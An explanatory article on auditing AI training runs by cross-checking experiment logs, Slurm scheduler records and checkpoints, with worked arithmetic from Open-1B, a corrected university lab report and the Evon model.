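# Cross-checking the experiment logs, scheduler records and checkpoints of an AI training run

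## What records does a training run leave, and why should they agree?

Auditors can cross-check training records to examine how a developer made an artificial intelligence model. A training run, the long computation that turns data into a working model, leaves a log of measurements, the computing cluster's record of which machines ran and for how long, and saved copies of the model. These all describe the same events, so the number of updates in the log, the hours on the cluster and the counter inside the saved model must be consistent. An auditor can test this with little more than multiplication.

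Suppose a developer states that a model is a narrow tool, such as one that completes computer code, and gives an auditor the training recipe, including the amount of text, the number of updates and the machines used. The auditor wants to know whether the developer did any other training. One worry is an undeclared stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. Such a stage could give the model abilities that no one would expect from the declared recipe.

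Inspecting the finished model does not establish how it was trained, because a model consists of billions of numbers that nobody can read as a programmer reads code. Aguirre and Millet pointed out in *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (2024) that a provider could give a false or partial account of the training without an outsider being able to tell. Repeating the training is expensive, and even a faithful repeat ends in slightly different numbers. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues explain in *OPEN-1B* (2026) that this happens because computers round the result of nearly every addition and different chips add long sums in different orders. They built their language model, Open-1B, so that a repeat comes out identical to the last bit. This made training about five times slower than optimised software allows, and most developers have not accepted such a slowdown.

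*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) defines a verification mechanism as a process or tool that makes one party more confident of another's compliance, usually by detecting violations. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists verifying training data and computing workloads among the field's unsolved problems. Cross-checking does not solve these problems, but most of the records it needs already exist, because engineers need them to notice a failing run, share machines and recover from a crash.

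### How training proceeds

A language model is a large set of numbers, called weights, which a fixed program combines with a text to predict what comes next. The text is split into tokens, pieces of roughly a word or less. Training usually starts from random weights. The program takes a batch of text, has the model predict each token from the tokens before it, and computes the loss, a measure of how wrong the predictions were. It then computes the gradient, which gives the direction to change each weight to reduce the loss, and a routine called the optimizer moves the weights a little in that direction. Each such update is called an optimizer step. The loss falls over many thousands of steps. In Open-1B, it fell from 6.59 to 2.58 on text that the developers kept out of training.

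The learning rate sets the size of each update, and the learning-rate schedule sets how that rate changes during the run. Open-1B's learning rate rose over the first 667 steps and then declined smoothly to a tenth of its peak. Common optimizers keep running averages of past gradients for every weight and a count of the steps so far, which together make up the optimizer state.

In a large run, no single processor can handle a whole batch at once. Each processor works through several small batches in turn, and the program adds up their gradients before the optimizer takes a step. Engineers call this gradient accumulation. In the longest phase of Open-1B's training, each of 48 GPUs (the chips that do most AI computation) processed four sequences of 4,096 tokens at a time, six times per step. The global batch size, which is the total amount of data all processors handle in one optimizer step,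 was therefore 4 × 48 × 6 = 1,152 sequences, or about 4.7 million tokens. An auditor who overlooked the accumulation would underestimate the batch size by a factor of six.

Large runs last for weeks, and machines fail during them. The training program therefore saves a checkpoint at intervals, which is a copy of the weights and usually whatever else it needs to resume. After a failure, the operators restart from the latest checkpoint and lose the work done since. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), by the infrastructure company Lablup, reports that training on a cluster of 504 GPUs broke off abnormally 23 times in 1,294 hours, or about once every 56 hours, and lost just under an hour of progress each time on average. The stretch of training between two restarts is called a segment, and Open-1B's run had seven.

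### The three main records

Three programs, or parts of programs, write the records on which most of the tests depend.

| Record | What writes it | Fields an auditor uses |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment log | The training program, as it runs | Configuration (batch size, sequence length, planned steps, learning-rate schedule); for each step its number, duration, speed, loss and often the size of the gradient |
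| Scheduler record | The cluster's scheduling software, for each job | Times of submission, start and end; number and names of the machines; final state; number of restarts |
| Checkpoint | A saving routine, usually inside the training program | Weights; optimizer state with its step counter; learning rate; position in the training data; latest loss |

*Understand logs and metrics*, a guide for MaxText, an open library for training language models, explains a real experiment log. The program first prints its whole configuration, the software versions and the number of processors, then prints one line per step. The last line of the guide's ten-step example shows step 9 (the count starts at zero), a duration of 5.667 seconds, a speed of 8,672.758 tokens per second on each processor and a loss of 10.374.

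Many developers send these lines to a tracking service such as Weights & Biases (W&B). According to its documentation, W&B also records processor use, the program's printed output and, if the user turns that option on, the version of the code. It accepts values only for the current step and the next one, so the ordinary logging command can't rewrite an earlier step. But someone could still start a new run and log invented numbers in order.

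The scheduler record comes from a separate program, the scheduler, which decides which jobs get which machines on a shared cluster. Slurm is a free, well-documented example. According to the manual for *sacct*, Slurm's command for displaying past jobs, the record covers a job from submission to end and includes the names of the machines and a closing state such as "completed", "cancelled", "timeout" or "node fail". It may also include the energy the job consumed, though that figure is reliable only if the job had its machines to itself. The record contains almost nothing about what the machines computed. The user can give the job any name, and Slurm keeps the script that launched the job only if an administrator has enabled this.

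An auditor who relies on the default settings of Slurm's sacct command will miss records. By default, it displays only jobs since midnight, and ordinary users see only their own. When a job is requeued and runs again under the same number, sacct displays only the most recent run, with a new submission time, unless the user asks for duplicates. The output can therefore omit part of a restarted training run even if nobody has hidden anything. Where a cluster keeps its accounts in a log file, Slurm by default lets only the system administrator read or write it, which limits tampering. Users with the right permissions can still edit a few fields afterwards, including the comment and one of the exit codes.

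Unlike logs and scheduler records, checkpoints contain the model itself. The weights are enough to use a model, but resuming training also requires the optimizer state, as Inkawhich (2018) explains in *Saving and Loading Models*, a PyTorch tutorial. It is also useful to save the point reached in the data and the latest loss. Such a file is often two to three times the size of the model alone. The ratio depends on numerical precision. Open-1B stores each weight in 16 bits and two running averages per weight in 32 bits each, so its optimizer state is four times the size of its weights. Donaghy and colleagues also save the number of documents consumed from each source and the exact state of the random-number generator that picks the next one. An auditor should ask for full checkpoints, because a file of bare weights has no step counter to compare with the other records.

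The experiment log and the checkpoint usually come from one program, run by one team, so agreement between them is weaker evidence that they are accurate than agreement between either one and the scheduler record.

### Supporting records

A run also leaves traces in systems built for other purposes. Files carry timestamps, although copying a file can change them. Hardware monitoring software records temperature, power draw and memory errors. If the developer rents its machines, as Open-1B's developers did from Google's cloud, the provider sends a bill.

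These traces can show when a run saved its checkpoints. Lablup and its partners collected readings from each machine every 30 seconds for 55 days. The processors were more than 99% busy during stable training, except for short dips about every two hours and thirteen minutes, and each dip coincided with a burst of writing to the storage system. The bursts were checkpoints, and the analysts counted 523 of them from storage traffic alone. An auditor with the same data could ask for all 523, or for an explanation of any that were missing. Five organisations ran the cluster together, including the model's developer, a cloud operator and the storage supplier. Records of one run may therefore be held by several companies, which makes them harder to collect but also harder to alter.

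### Two identities

Nearly all the arithmetic in a cross-check rests on two identities:

- tokens = optimizer steps × tokens per step
- processor-hours = processors × hours

In a small hypothetical run, eight processors each take 5 sequences of 1,000 tokens at a time, and the program accumulates gradients over 2 such rounds per step. Each step therefore uses 8 × 5 × 2 = 80 sequences, or 80,000 tokens. If the log ends after 900 steps, the model has trained on 900 × 80,000 = 72 million tokens. The log then agrees with the developer's other records if the developer declares 72 million tokens and the final checkpoint's step counter is at 900.

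Suppose the log shows that each step took 32 seconds. The 900 steps then took 28,800 seconds, or 8 hours, which on 8 processors is 64 processor-hours. If the scheduler record shows that the job held its 8 processors for 10 hours, it used 80 processor-hours. The extra 16 are unexplained compute, meaning processor time that no declared work accounts for. Loading data, saving checkpoints and testing the model might have used that time, but it would also be enough for another 225 steps.

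Throughput, the run's speed in tokens per second, links the two identities, because dividing the number of tokens by throughput gives time. A false figure in one record therefore tends to create a discrepancy with another. When the batch size or the number of machines changes during a run, the auditor applies each identity to each phase separately and adds up the results.

Logged figures seldom match a recalculation exactly. In MaxText's worked example, 24 sequences of 2,048 tokens in 5.667 seconds should give 8,673.372 tokens per second, but the log has 8,672.758 because the program rounded the duration before printing it. Differences in what counts as a token can cause a larger discrepancy. The four processors in the example handle 196,608 token positions per step, but short texts leave some positions empty, and the program fills them with padding. On a real dataset, two successive steps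 contained 163,259 and 155,934 tokens of actual text. An auditor needs to know how each quantity is defined before multiplying, because a developer who counts only text and an auditor who counts all positions would disagree here by about a fifth without either making an error.

### Careless, altered and fabricated records

The meaning of a match or mismatch depends on how the records were produced. In the most common case, the developer is honest but the records are careless. Engineers lose log files, change settings partway through a run and count things differently. In Lablup's report, the tracking service shows 23 abnormal endings, while the tally of hardware and operating failures has 17 events. Both numbers are right, because the first counts training sessions that were cut short and the second counts faults in the cluster. Some honest entries are even physically impossible. The second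 line of MaxText's example log gives a step time of 0.319 seconds and a computing speed more than five times the chip's maximum, because of a timing quirk at start-up that disappears a few steps later. An auditor who treated every such entry as evidence of deceit would accuse honest developers.

Cross-checking works best when someone has altered one record and left the others alone. Suppose the developer of the invented run had trained for 1,200 steps and then deleted the last 300 lines of the log. The checkpoint's counter would still read 1,200, and the job would have lasted at least 10 hours and 40 minutes, when the steps left in the log would take only 8 hours. The developer could easily reset the counter, but would also have to shorten the job in the scheduler's records, to which the training team may have no access, and perhaps alter the power readings and the bill as well.

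Someone who fabricates the whole set can easily make the arithmetic agree. The identities are public, so the forger can choose a number of steps and use a short script to calculate the tokens and hours, then write a log, a job list and a step counter that match. If the forger has been careful, consistency tests cannot expose the set. The auditor needs evidence from outside the set, either a record that the forger could not write or a replay, in which the auditor re-runs some steps from a checkpoint and compares the result.

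Records can therefore agree without being true, because someone may have falsified them to match, and accurate records can differ, as in the case of the padding tokens. Aguirre and Millet add that competition and the improvised nature of the work already encourage developers to under-report how much training went into a model, even without an elaborate plot.

A developer can also mislead an auditor without falsifying anything. The undeclared reinforcement learning could have run as a separate job after the declared training, with its own log and checkpoints. The developer would hand over the declared run's records, which would be genuine and consistent, along with the checkpoint from before the extra stage. Comparing these with one another would not reveal the omission, but the approach that Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting might. The data centre keeps a register of what all its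 chips did, outsiders check the register, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. An auditor using this approach would ask for the scheduler's complete list of jobs over the whole period, including jobs the developer considers irrelevant.

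## Do the step counts, token counts and checkpoints match?

An auditor can begin with the run's configuration, its log and a list of the saved files. The configuration sets how many tokens go into each step and how often the program saves. From these settings the auditor can work out how many checkpoints the run should have left, what they should be called and what numbers they should contain. It is best to write these predictions down before opening the checkpoint folder, because almost any list of files looks reasonable without figures to compare it with.

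### Predicting the files

The declared number of tokens and the global batch size give the number of steps, *N*. If the program saves every *k* steps and at the final step, the run leaves *N*/*k* checkpoints, rounded up. The hypothetical 900-step run described earlier, saving every 200 steps, would leave five, at steps 200, 400, 600, 800 and 900.

Some programs also save the untrained model at step 0. In *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training*, the Allen Institute for AI reports saving one series of checkpoints every 1,000 steps for 37,000 steps. An auditor should expect 37 checkpoints, or 38 if the series includes step 0.

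The save interval has to come from the settings the program actually used, because defaults vary widely. AMD's *Checkpoint management*, a guide for training on that company's chips, lists a default of one checkpoint every 20,000 steps. By default, nanochat's *base_train.py*, the main script of a small open program for training language models, saves only when the run ends.

Checkpoint names usually contain the step number. In nanochat's *checkpoint management* guide, a save at step 500 produces `model_000500.pt` for the weights, `meta_000500.json` for the settings and counters, and one file of optimizer state per processor, starting with `optim_000500_rank0.pt`. A run on eight processors adds ten files at each save. In OLMo-core, Ai2's training library, *Source code for olmo_core.train.checkpoint* creates a folder called `step500` instead.

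File sizes are another check on what checkpoints contain. *GeoNexus*, a release of 130-million-parameter models, has 152 checkpoints from 20 runs and takes up about 207 gigabytes, or 1.36 gigabytes per checkpoint. Weights alone, at four bytes each, would need 0.52 gigabytes. *GeoNexus* says that every file includes the full optimizer state, which fits the larger size.

Missing files often have an innocent explanation. The nanochat guide recommends deleting intermediate checkpoints to save space, and OLMo-core can mark a checkpoint as "ephemeral" in its metadata. When OLMo-core saves to a local disk, it first writes to a folder whose name ends in `-tmp`, then renames it, so a leftover `step500-tmp` folder suggests that a crash interrupted the save. An extra file needs more explanation, especially one whose step number lies beyond the declared end of the run or between two scheduled saves.

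A complete set of correctly named files may still come from a different run. Ai2 produced its early-training series after finishing the original model, and says so openly. If it hadn't, an auditor could easily have mistaken the files for records of the original training.

### Comparing the numbers inside

Next, the auditor opens each checkpoint and compares its contents with the log at the same step:

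1. The step counter in the optimizer state should equal the number of updates in the log.
2. The learning rate should be the one that the schedule gives for that step.
3. The position in the training data should fit the number of tokens consumed.

These numbers may be in different files. The Kempner Institute's *Source code for kempnerforge.checkpoint.manager* puts the learning-rate scheduler, the data position and the training metadata in one file, and the weights and optimizer state elsewhere. A nanochat checkpoint has a metadata file with the step number, the data position, the accumulated training time and a copy of the user's settings for the script. That copy is especially useful because the program makes it automatically, without relying on anyone's memory.

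Small offsets between the records are normal. The nanochat script numbers its steps from zero and saves each checkpoint before running the step with the same number, so checkpoint 500 follows the log line for step 499. The script also fetches the next batch of data while the processors are still working on the current one, so the saved data position is slightly ahead of the training. An auditor can recognise these offsets because they are the same at every checkpoint.

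Larger differences can also have harmless causes. If the operators resume a nanochat run on a different number of processors, the program discards the optimizer state and starts a new one. The optimizer's counter then returns to zero while the training step continues from, say, 5,000. AMD's software has a fine-tuning option that loads trained weights and resets the step counter. A low counter therefore does not prove that a model has had little training, and the auditor has to ask where its starting weights came from.

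### A run that passes: Open-1B

Open-1B is a good subject for these tests because its batch size increased twice. Donaghy and colleagues made both increases at fixed token counts by changing only the gradient accumulation. Each step used four accumulation rounds up to 4 billion tokens, six up to 360 billion, and twelve up to 400 billion.

| Phase | Tokens per step | Steps | Tokens consumed by the end |
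|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up, to 4 billion | 3,145,728 | 1,272 | 4,001,366,016 |
| Main, to 360 billion | 4,718,592 | 75,446 | 360,000,258,048 |
| Late, to 400 billion | 9,437,184 | 4,239 | 400,004,481,024 |

The steps add up to 80,957, exactly the number that Donaghy and colleagues report, if the auditor carries the overshoot from one phase into the next. The last step of the warm-up phase takes the total about 1.4 million tokens past 4 billion, so the main phase has slightly fewer tokens left to process. Dividing each phase separately and rounding up gives 80,958. A difference of one step doesn't matter, but an auditor who ignored the phases and used the main batch size throughout would predict 84,771 steps, and nearly 4,000 would seem to be missing.

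A total can be correct even if something went wrong during the run, so intermediate points are worth checking. Donaghy and colleagues list the step at which the run reached each of nine token totals. Up to 360 billion tokens, the predicted step for a total of *T* tokens is 1,272 + (*T* − 4,001,366,016) / 4,718,592. The prediction in the last row of the table below is based on the late batch size.

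| Tokens (billions) | Predicted step | Reported step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,543.3 | 2,544 |
| 50 | 11,020.4 | 11,021 |
| 100 | 21,616.8 | 21,617 |
| 150 | 32,213.1 | 32,214 |
| 200 | 42,809.5 | 42,810 |
| 250 | 53,405.9 | 53,406 |
| 300 | 64,002.3 | 64,003 |
| 350 | 74,598.7 | 74,599 |
| 400 | 80,956.5 | 80,957 |

Every reported figure is the prediction rounded up to a whole step. The developers could have calculated these rows from the schedule, in which case they would match regardless of what happened on the cluster. The counters in the released checkpoints are better evidence, and anyone can check them.

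Saving every 100 steps gives 809 checkpoints, the last at step 80,900. Donaghy and colleagues also tested a checkpoint from step 80,957, so the program must have saved once more at the end, for a total of 810. A full checkpoint needs about 16 gigabytes, so the whole set should occupy roughly 13 terabytes.

The run has seven segments, so it restarted six times, each time from the latest checkpoint. Every segment after the first should therefore begin from a multiple of 100. The restarts do not change the predicted number of checkpoints, but the combined logs will contain some steps twice.

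Ten steps did not update the model. To handle sudden jumps in the gradient, the training program skipped five optimizer steps whenever the gradient's size went above 5. This happened at step 1,782, where the size was 5.78, and at step 43,737, where it was 6.88. The program still advanced the step number and used up the data for each skipped step. If it had used up the data without advancing the step number, the steps reported at the milestones would be five too low from 10 billion tokens onwards and ten too low from 250 billion, and they are not. The weights therefore changed at most 80,947 times, and an optimizer counter ten below the step number would not be suspicious.

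The largest gradient of the run, 7.06, came at step 247, but the program did not skip anything there. Perhaps the skipping rule was inactive during warm-up. An auditor could check this in the training code, which the developers have published.

The learning rate gives a separate check on the step counter. Open-1B's schedule depends on tokens consumed, not steps. After the warm-up, the rate follows a cosine curve from 0.00045 down to 0.000045 at 400 billion tokens. If the curve starts where the warm-up ends, the checkpoint nearest 200 billion tokens should contain a rate of about 0.000249. An auditor who wrongly assumed a schedule based on steps would expect 0.000232 and see a 7% discrepancy in an accurate record.

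An auditor can also predict the data position. The developers prepared 450.5 billion tokens of text and used 400 billion, or 89% of each source. The largest source has 240 million web pages, so its document counter should end near 213 million, and no source should have begun a second pass. An exact figure would also have to account for the program taking 4,097 tokens from the data for each sequence of 4,096, because the model needs a next token to predict at the final position. Over the whole run, this uses about 98 million more tokens than the training total.

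### A report that failed: two desktop computers

*Dual-Node NVIDIA DGX Spark over Tailscale* (Iyer, 2026) describes how a laboratory at Grambling State University trained a small language model with nanochat on two DGX Sparks, desktop computers that NVIDIA builds for AI work. Iyer published the report in August 2026, then checked it against the checkpoint metadata, the shell histories (lists of commands users had typed) and the lifetimes of the containers (the packaged software environments in which the programs ran). Several figures were wrong, and Iyer issued a second version in October.

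| Quantity | August version | October version |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per step | 131,072 | 1,048,576 |
| Total tokens | 653 million | 5.22 billion |
| Tokens per second | 1,890 | 16,540 |
| Seconds per step | 69.4 | 63.4 |
| Save interval | 500 steps | Never, except at the end |

The most serious error was in the batch size. In August, Iyer multiplied 2 machines by 32 sequences by 2,048 tokens and got 131,072 tokens. The machines processed that many in one round, but the program accumulated gradients over eight rounds before each update. The step count of 4,980 was right, so the report understated the total training eightfold. If a rule had applied above some amount of training, an honest laboratory making this error could have crossed the threshold and reported that it was well below.

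The launch command in the August report does not include the batch size. In a later copy of nanochat's *base_train.py*, the program calculates the batch size unless the user sets one. It starts from 524,288 tokens, the best size for a 12-layer reference model, and multiplies by the ratio of the two models' ideal training lengths raised to the power 0.383. The laboratory's model had 20 layers and, as the script counts them, 3.95 times as many parameters as the reference, which makes the ratio 3.95. Raising that to the power 0.383 gives 1.69, so the result is about 887,000 tokens, which the program rounds to the nearest power of two, 1,048,576. An auditor could therefore have recovered the correct figure from the code and the number of layers.

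However, an auditor who relied on an older copy of the script, which uses 524,288 tokens for every model, would have been wrong by a factor of two. Iyer's August version did not identify which version of the code the laboratory used, but the October version does.

Both copies of the script also set a default training length of 10.5 tokens per parameter, again counting only some of the parameters. For this model that is about 4.6 billion tokens, seven times the August total. The October total works out at 12 tokens per parameter, close enough to suggest a slightly different setting. The data position in the checkpoint would have been a more direct test, because after 5.22 billion tokens the program would have read about eight times as far into the training text as the August figures imply.

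A careful reader could have caught the error from the August report alone. Its table lists a trial run of a 12-layer model on a single machine, which took about 10 hours to complete 2,520 steps of 65,536 tokens at 36,700 tokens per second. At that speed, the steps would have taken 75 minutes, but they would take 10.0 hours if each had eight times as many tokens.

The row for the main run shows no such conflict, because Iyer had calculated its speed by dividing 131,072 tokens by 69.4 seconds. The mistaken batch size therefore went into both figures, and they agreed. An auditor should find out which numbers in a report were measured and which were calculated from the others, because a calculated number can't be used to check the figures that went into it.

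A save interval of 500 steps should have produced ten checkpoints, nine at multiples of 500 and one at step 4,980, but only the final one exists. The settings stored in it give the interval as −1, which in nanochat means saving only at the end. This explains the nine missing checkpoints without anyone having deleted them to save space. The August report warns that this default is unacceptable for a run lasting several days, but its author evidently did not realise that the laboratory had used it.

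Iyer also corrected the number of fine-tuning steps. Fine-tuning is a shorter stage of training on specialised examples, which here included computer security advisories. The August version reported about 2,700 steps of 8,192 tokens in about 15 hours for each of two runs. That is roughly 410 tokens per second, whereas each machine had handled about 8,300 per second with the same model during the main training. Fine-tuning can be less efficient because short conversations leave empty positions in a batch, but a twentyfold drop is hard to believe. The steps, the batch size or the hours could be wrong, and the arithmetic alone is not enough to tell which. The reported step count can be checked against the step number in the fine-tuned checkpoint.

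Both figures for seconds per step are correct, because they measure different things. At 69.4 seconds each, 4,980 steps take 96 hours, the full four days of the run. At 63.4 seconds, they take 87.7 hours. The lower figure comes from nanochat's own timer, which leaves out the slow first steps and the time spent evaluating and saving the model.

The difference is 8.3 hours. At nanochat's default of one evaluation every 250 steps, the run would have paused 20 times, for an average of 25 minutes each. That is plausible because on the laboratory's first attempt at the run, an evaluation ran for about 17 minutes before the program stopped. The change of timer also explains why the corrected speed is 8.75 times the August figure rather than exactly eight.

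The surviving records are not enough to check everything. The laboratory switched off W&B, so no outside service held a copy of the log, and only one of the two machines printed its progress. With a single checkpoint, an auditor can compare the counters with the log only at the end of the run. The October version also discloses a change to the code for fine-tuning on several machines at once, but the August table listed both fine-tuning runs on one machine, and an outside auditor would want to know which is right.

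Nothing in this history suggests dishonesty, since Iyer found the errors and published the corrections. But the August report contained an eightfold error in the quantity that matters most to someone looking for undeclared training, and the checkpoint alone was enough to disprove the stated save interval.

### What the counters miss

Every number in these tests comes from a file that the developer controls. A nanochat metadata file is plain text, so anyone can change its step number in an editor. Changing the optimizer's counter takes a few lines of code.

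If Open-1B's developers had continued training for another 2,000 steps on undisclosed data, they could have deleted the extra log lines and saved the new weights in the final checkpoint with the step counter, learning rate and data position of step 80,957. The number of files and the milestones would still match, and every comparison in this section would succeed. They could also have hidden the extra training between two earlier checkpoints by renumbering everything afterwards to match. A replay would expose the substitution because Open-1B's steps are exactly repeatable, but few other models can be replayed exactly.

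An incomplete edit, such as one that resets the step counter but not the data position, still leaves a contradiction. Even a complete edit of the log and checkpoints doesn't change the cluster's own records. At the speed of Open-1B's final phase, 2,000 more steps would have occupied all 48 GPUs for about 26 hours.

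## Do the job durations and machine allocations fit the logged speed?

The scheduler measures machine time separately from the training program. An auditor can use the logged tokens and the scheduler's hours to work out how fast each processor must have run. If the result exceeds what the hardware can do, at least one record is wrong. If it is far below what similar runs achieve, the machines had time for other work, and the developer should be able to explain what they were doing.

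### What the accounting table records

Each entry in Slurm's accounting table has more than a hundred fields, but an auditor needs only about ten of them.

| Field | Meaning | Use in an audit |
|---|---|---|
| `Start`, `End` | When the job began and ended | Matching the job to lines in the log |
| `ElapsedRaw` | Elapsed time in seconds | Calculating processor-hours |
| `Suspended` | How long the job was paused | Removing time when other jobs could use the processors |
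| `AllocNodes`, `NodeList` | Number and names of the machines | Checking the size of the run |
| `AllocTRES` | All resources allocated to the job, including GPUs if the cluster tracks them | Counting processors |
| `State`, `FailedNode` | How the job ended, and which machine's failure killed it | Explaining interruptions |
| `Restarts` | Number of times the job restarted | Knowing how many entries to expect |
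| `SLUID` | An identifier that changes with every restart | Telling apart runs with the same job number |

The `CPUTime` field is easy to misread because it multiplies the elapsed time by the number of CPUs, not GPUs. If a job holds a machine with 8 GPUs and 96 CPUs for 10 hours, it uses 80 GPU-hours, but its `CPUTime` is 960 hours.

The display options also affect what the table shows. Programs launched within a job get their own entries, so adding up every entry counts the same hours more than once. The `--allocations` option leaves these extra entries out. The `--truncate` option cuts off any part of a job that falls outside the requested dates, which is right for totalling a fixed period but makes a job that began earlier look shorter than it was. The display covers only one cluster by default, so a developer with two could accidentally produce an incomplete list.

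### Matching jobs to the log

The job number is the most reliable way to match a job to a stretch of the log. Slurm passes it to the training program, and many programs save it with their settings. If a job was restarted, the auditor also needs the `SLUID` or the times to tell its runs apart. If the log has no job number, the auditor can still check that every line falls between the start and end of some job, after allowing for time zones, and that the number of processors in the log matches the allocation.

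Suppose that the hypothetical 900-step run, which saved a checkpoint every 200 steps, broke off once when a machine failed. Its two entries and the matching parts of the log might look like this:

| Job run | Start and end | Processors | Final state | Steps in the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 08:00–13:00 | 8 | Node fail | 1–530 |
| Second | 13:20–18:20 | 8 | Completed | 401–900 |

The two entries add up to 10 hours, or 80 processor-hours, while 900 steps of 32 seconds take only 64. According to the matched log, the program ran steps 401 to 530 twice, which explains 9.2 of the extra 16 processor-hours. The remaining 6.8 equal 51 minutes on all eight processors. Two start-ups, four or five checkpoint saves and the time before the failure was noticed could easily take that long.

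Real job lists are longer and messier. The 504-GPU cluster that Lablup studied ran 224 multi-machine training sessions in 73 days. Software could automatically retry a failed session, typically after 11 minutes. Twelve such chains of retries contained 73 attempts, and only four chains ended in success. An auditor should expect many jobs with few or no log lines, but should keep them in the total, because undeclared training would also look like a job without a log.

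### From tokens to utilisation

The main test has three steps:

- speed per processor = tokens logged ÷ (processors × active seconds)
- arithmetic per second ≈ 6 × parameters × speed per processor
- utilisation = arithmetic per second ÷ the processor's peak rate

The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes two, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards through the model to compute the gradient takes about four more.

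Utilisation cannot exceed 100% over a whole job, though timing quirks can make it appear to for a single step. The auditor must calculate utilisation from the chip's peak speed at the precision the job used, because chips process less precise numbers faster. An H100 GPU can perform 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on 8-bit ones, so a fast 8-bit run could seem to exceed 100% if the auditor used the 16-bit figure.

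The formula also needs correcting for sparse models, long texts and recomputation. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti et al., 2026) provides good data for this. Gnani.AI adapted an NVIDIA model to Indian languages using 256 H200 GPUs, each with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second. The resulting model, Evon, is sparse, meaning each token passes through only a small part of it.

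Evon has 31.75 billion parameters, of which 3.31 billion are active for any one token. In the first stage of its main training, each GPU processed 10,826 tokens per second. Putting the number of active parameters into the formula gives 215 trillion operations per second, or a utilisation of 22%. An auditor who used the total number of parameters would get 2,062 trillion, more than twice the peak, and might wrongly conclude that the company had invented its log.

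Text length matters because of attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to those before it. Its work grows with the length of the text, and the 6 × parameters rule leaves it out. If every token attends to all earlier ones, the missing operations per token are:

6 × attention layers × attention width × sequence length

This counts only the pairs of tokens that the model needs. Some developers count every pair in the sequence, which doubles the figure. Evon has six attention layers with a width of 4,096. Its developers trained it first on sequences of 8,192 tokens and later on 131,072.

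| Evon's main training | 8,192-token sequences | 131,072-token sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second per GPU | 10,826 | 6,563 |
| Attention, billions of operations per token | 1.21 | 19.33 |
| All operations per token as reported, billions | 22.79 | 40.91 |
| Utilisation from active parameters alone | 21.8% | 13.2% |
| Utilisation as reported | 25.0% | 27.2% |

The attention formula predicts that the longer sequences add 18.12 billion operations per token, exactly the difference between the two reported totals. The GPUs did slightly more work in the long-text stage, but they seem to have done far less if these extra operations are left out.

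Recomputation has the opposite effect. A program can save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them when it needs them for the gradient. Repeating all of the forward work raises the computation from six operations per parameter to eight. Most developers leave the repeated work out of their utilisation figures, so a run with a reported utilisation of 30% may be using 40% of the hardware's capacity. With full recomputation, a figure reported this way cannot exceed 75%.

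Whether utilisation is suspiciously low depends on the software and the size of the cluster. Evon's utilisation was 25–27% in its main training and 31–33% in fine-tuning. Donaghy and colleagues tested Open-1B's design in standard software and got 40.5% on 8 GPUs but only 26.6% on 48, because larger clusters spend more time exchanging gradients. Similarly, Lablup reports that speed fell by 22% when a run grew from 16 machines to 60. In the same project, a data-loading fault made start-up take over eight hours. If all 480 training GPUs were waiting, they would have spent more than 3,800 GPU-hours without processing any tokens.

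Monitoring software often uses the name "GPU utilisation" for a different quantity, the share of time the GPU was doing anything at all. A GPU can be busy 99% of the time and still perform a small fraction of the arithmetic it is capable of, so an auditor should not accept a high reading as proof of an efficient run.

### Testing Open-1B's step times

The timings of Open-1B allow a more detailed test, because the developers changed the amount of gradient accumulation during the run. A simple model of the time per step is:

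step time = fixed cost + accumulation rounds × time per round

The fixed time covers work that happens once per step, however much data the step uses. For Open-1B, this was mainly about 6.0 seconds computing hashes (short codes that would reveal any later change to the weights, data or optimizer state) and about 2.6 seconds combining gradients across the six machines. Donaghy and colleagues measured these times in separate trials of 30 steps, with hashing on and off and with different numbers of machines.

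In the main phase, the median step took 28.0 seconds and had six accumulation rounds. Subtracting the 8.6 seconds of fixed overhead leaves 19.4 seconds for the rounds, or 3.23 seconds each. The late phase had twelve rounds per step, so the predicted step time is 8.6 + 38.8 = 47.4 seconds. The reported median is within 1% of that, at 47.1 seconds.

An auditor without the separate trials could estimate the time per round and the fixed cost from the step times. Six more rounds added 19.1 seconds, or 3.18 seconds per round, which leaves a fixed cost of 8.9 seconds, close to the measured 8.6. This also tests the batch size, which the Grambling laboratory got wrong by a factor of eight. If the Open-1B team had written twelve rounds in the configuration but kept running six, the steps would have stayed at about 28 seconds.

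The same model gives a step time for the warm-up phase, which had four rounds, and so a duration for the whole run.

| Phase | Rounds per step | Seconds per step | Steps | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 4 | 21.5 (predicted) | 1,272 | 0.32 |
| Main | 6 | 28.0 | 75,446 | 24.45 |
| Late | 12 | 47.1 | 4,239 | 2.31 |
| Total | | | 80,957 | 27.08 |

Donaghy and colleagues report 27.8 days of active training, about 17 hours more. If the active time includes everything the program did, repeated steps and checkpoints could account for the difference. Repeating about 50 steps after each of the six restarts would take 2.3 hours in all. The developers also tested the model on held-out text at every checkpoint, and saving and testing about 810 checkpoints would take the other 15 hours at 67 seconds each. A few unusually slow steps could also have contributed, since they would barely change a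 median.

From start to finish, the run lasted 29.5 days, because the team spent 1.7 days fixing failures and other engineering problems. On 48 GPUs, the three durations become:

- 31,200 GPU-hours for the steps alone
- 32,026 GPU-hours of active training
- 33,984 GPU-hours over the whole calendar period

The scheduler's entries should be close to the middle figure if jobs ended whenever training stopped, and closer to the highest if jobs kept their machines during repairs. The cloud provider's bill could match the highest figure in either case, because the developers may have kept renting idle machines. If a report doesn't define processor-hours, its figure can therefore differ from an accurate scheduler record by several per cent.

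The speed per GPU also changed during the run, even though the machines and software did not. It rose 19%, from about 3,510 tokens per second in the main phase to 4,170 in the late phase, because each late-phase step spread the same fixed overhead over twice as many tokens. An auditor who compared the phases without the step-time model might not be able to explain the increase.

Open-1B's utilisation is far below the range for ordinary runs. With 1.61 billion parameters, the basic formula gives 34 trillion operations per second in the main phase, or 3.4% of the round peak of 1,000 trillion that the developers use. Their figures imply about 11.3 billion operations per token instead of the formula's 9.7 billion, which raises utilisation to 4.0%. They state a utilisation of around 5%, but the matching measurement of 5.1% comes from a test with hashing switched off, and the released run had hashing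 on.

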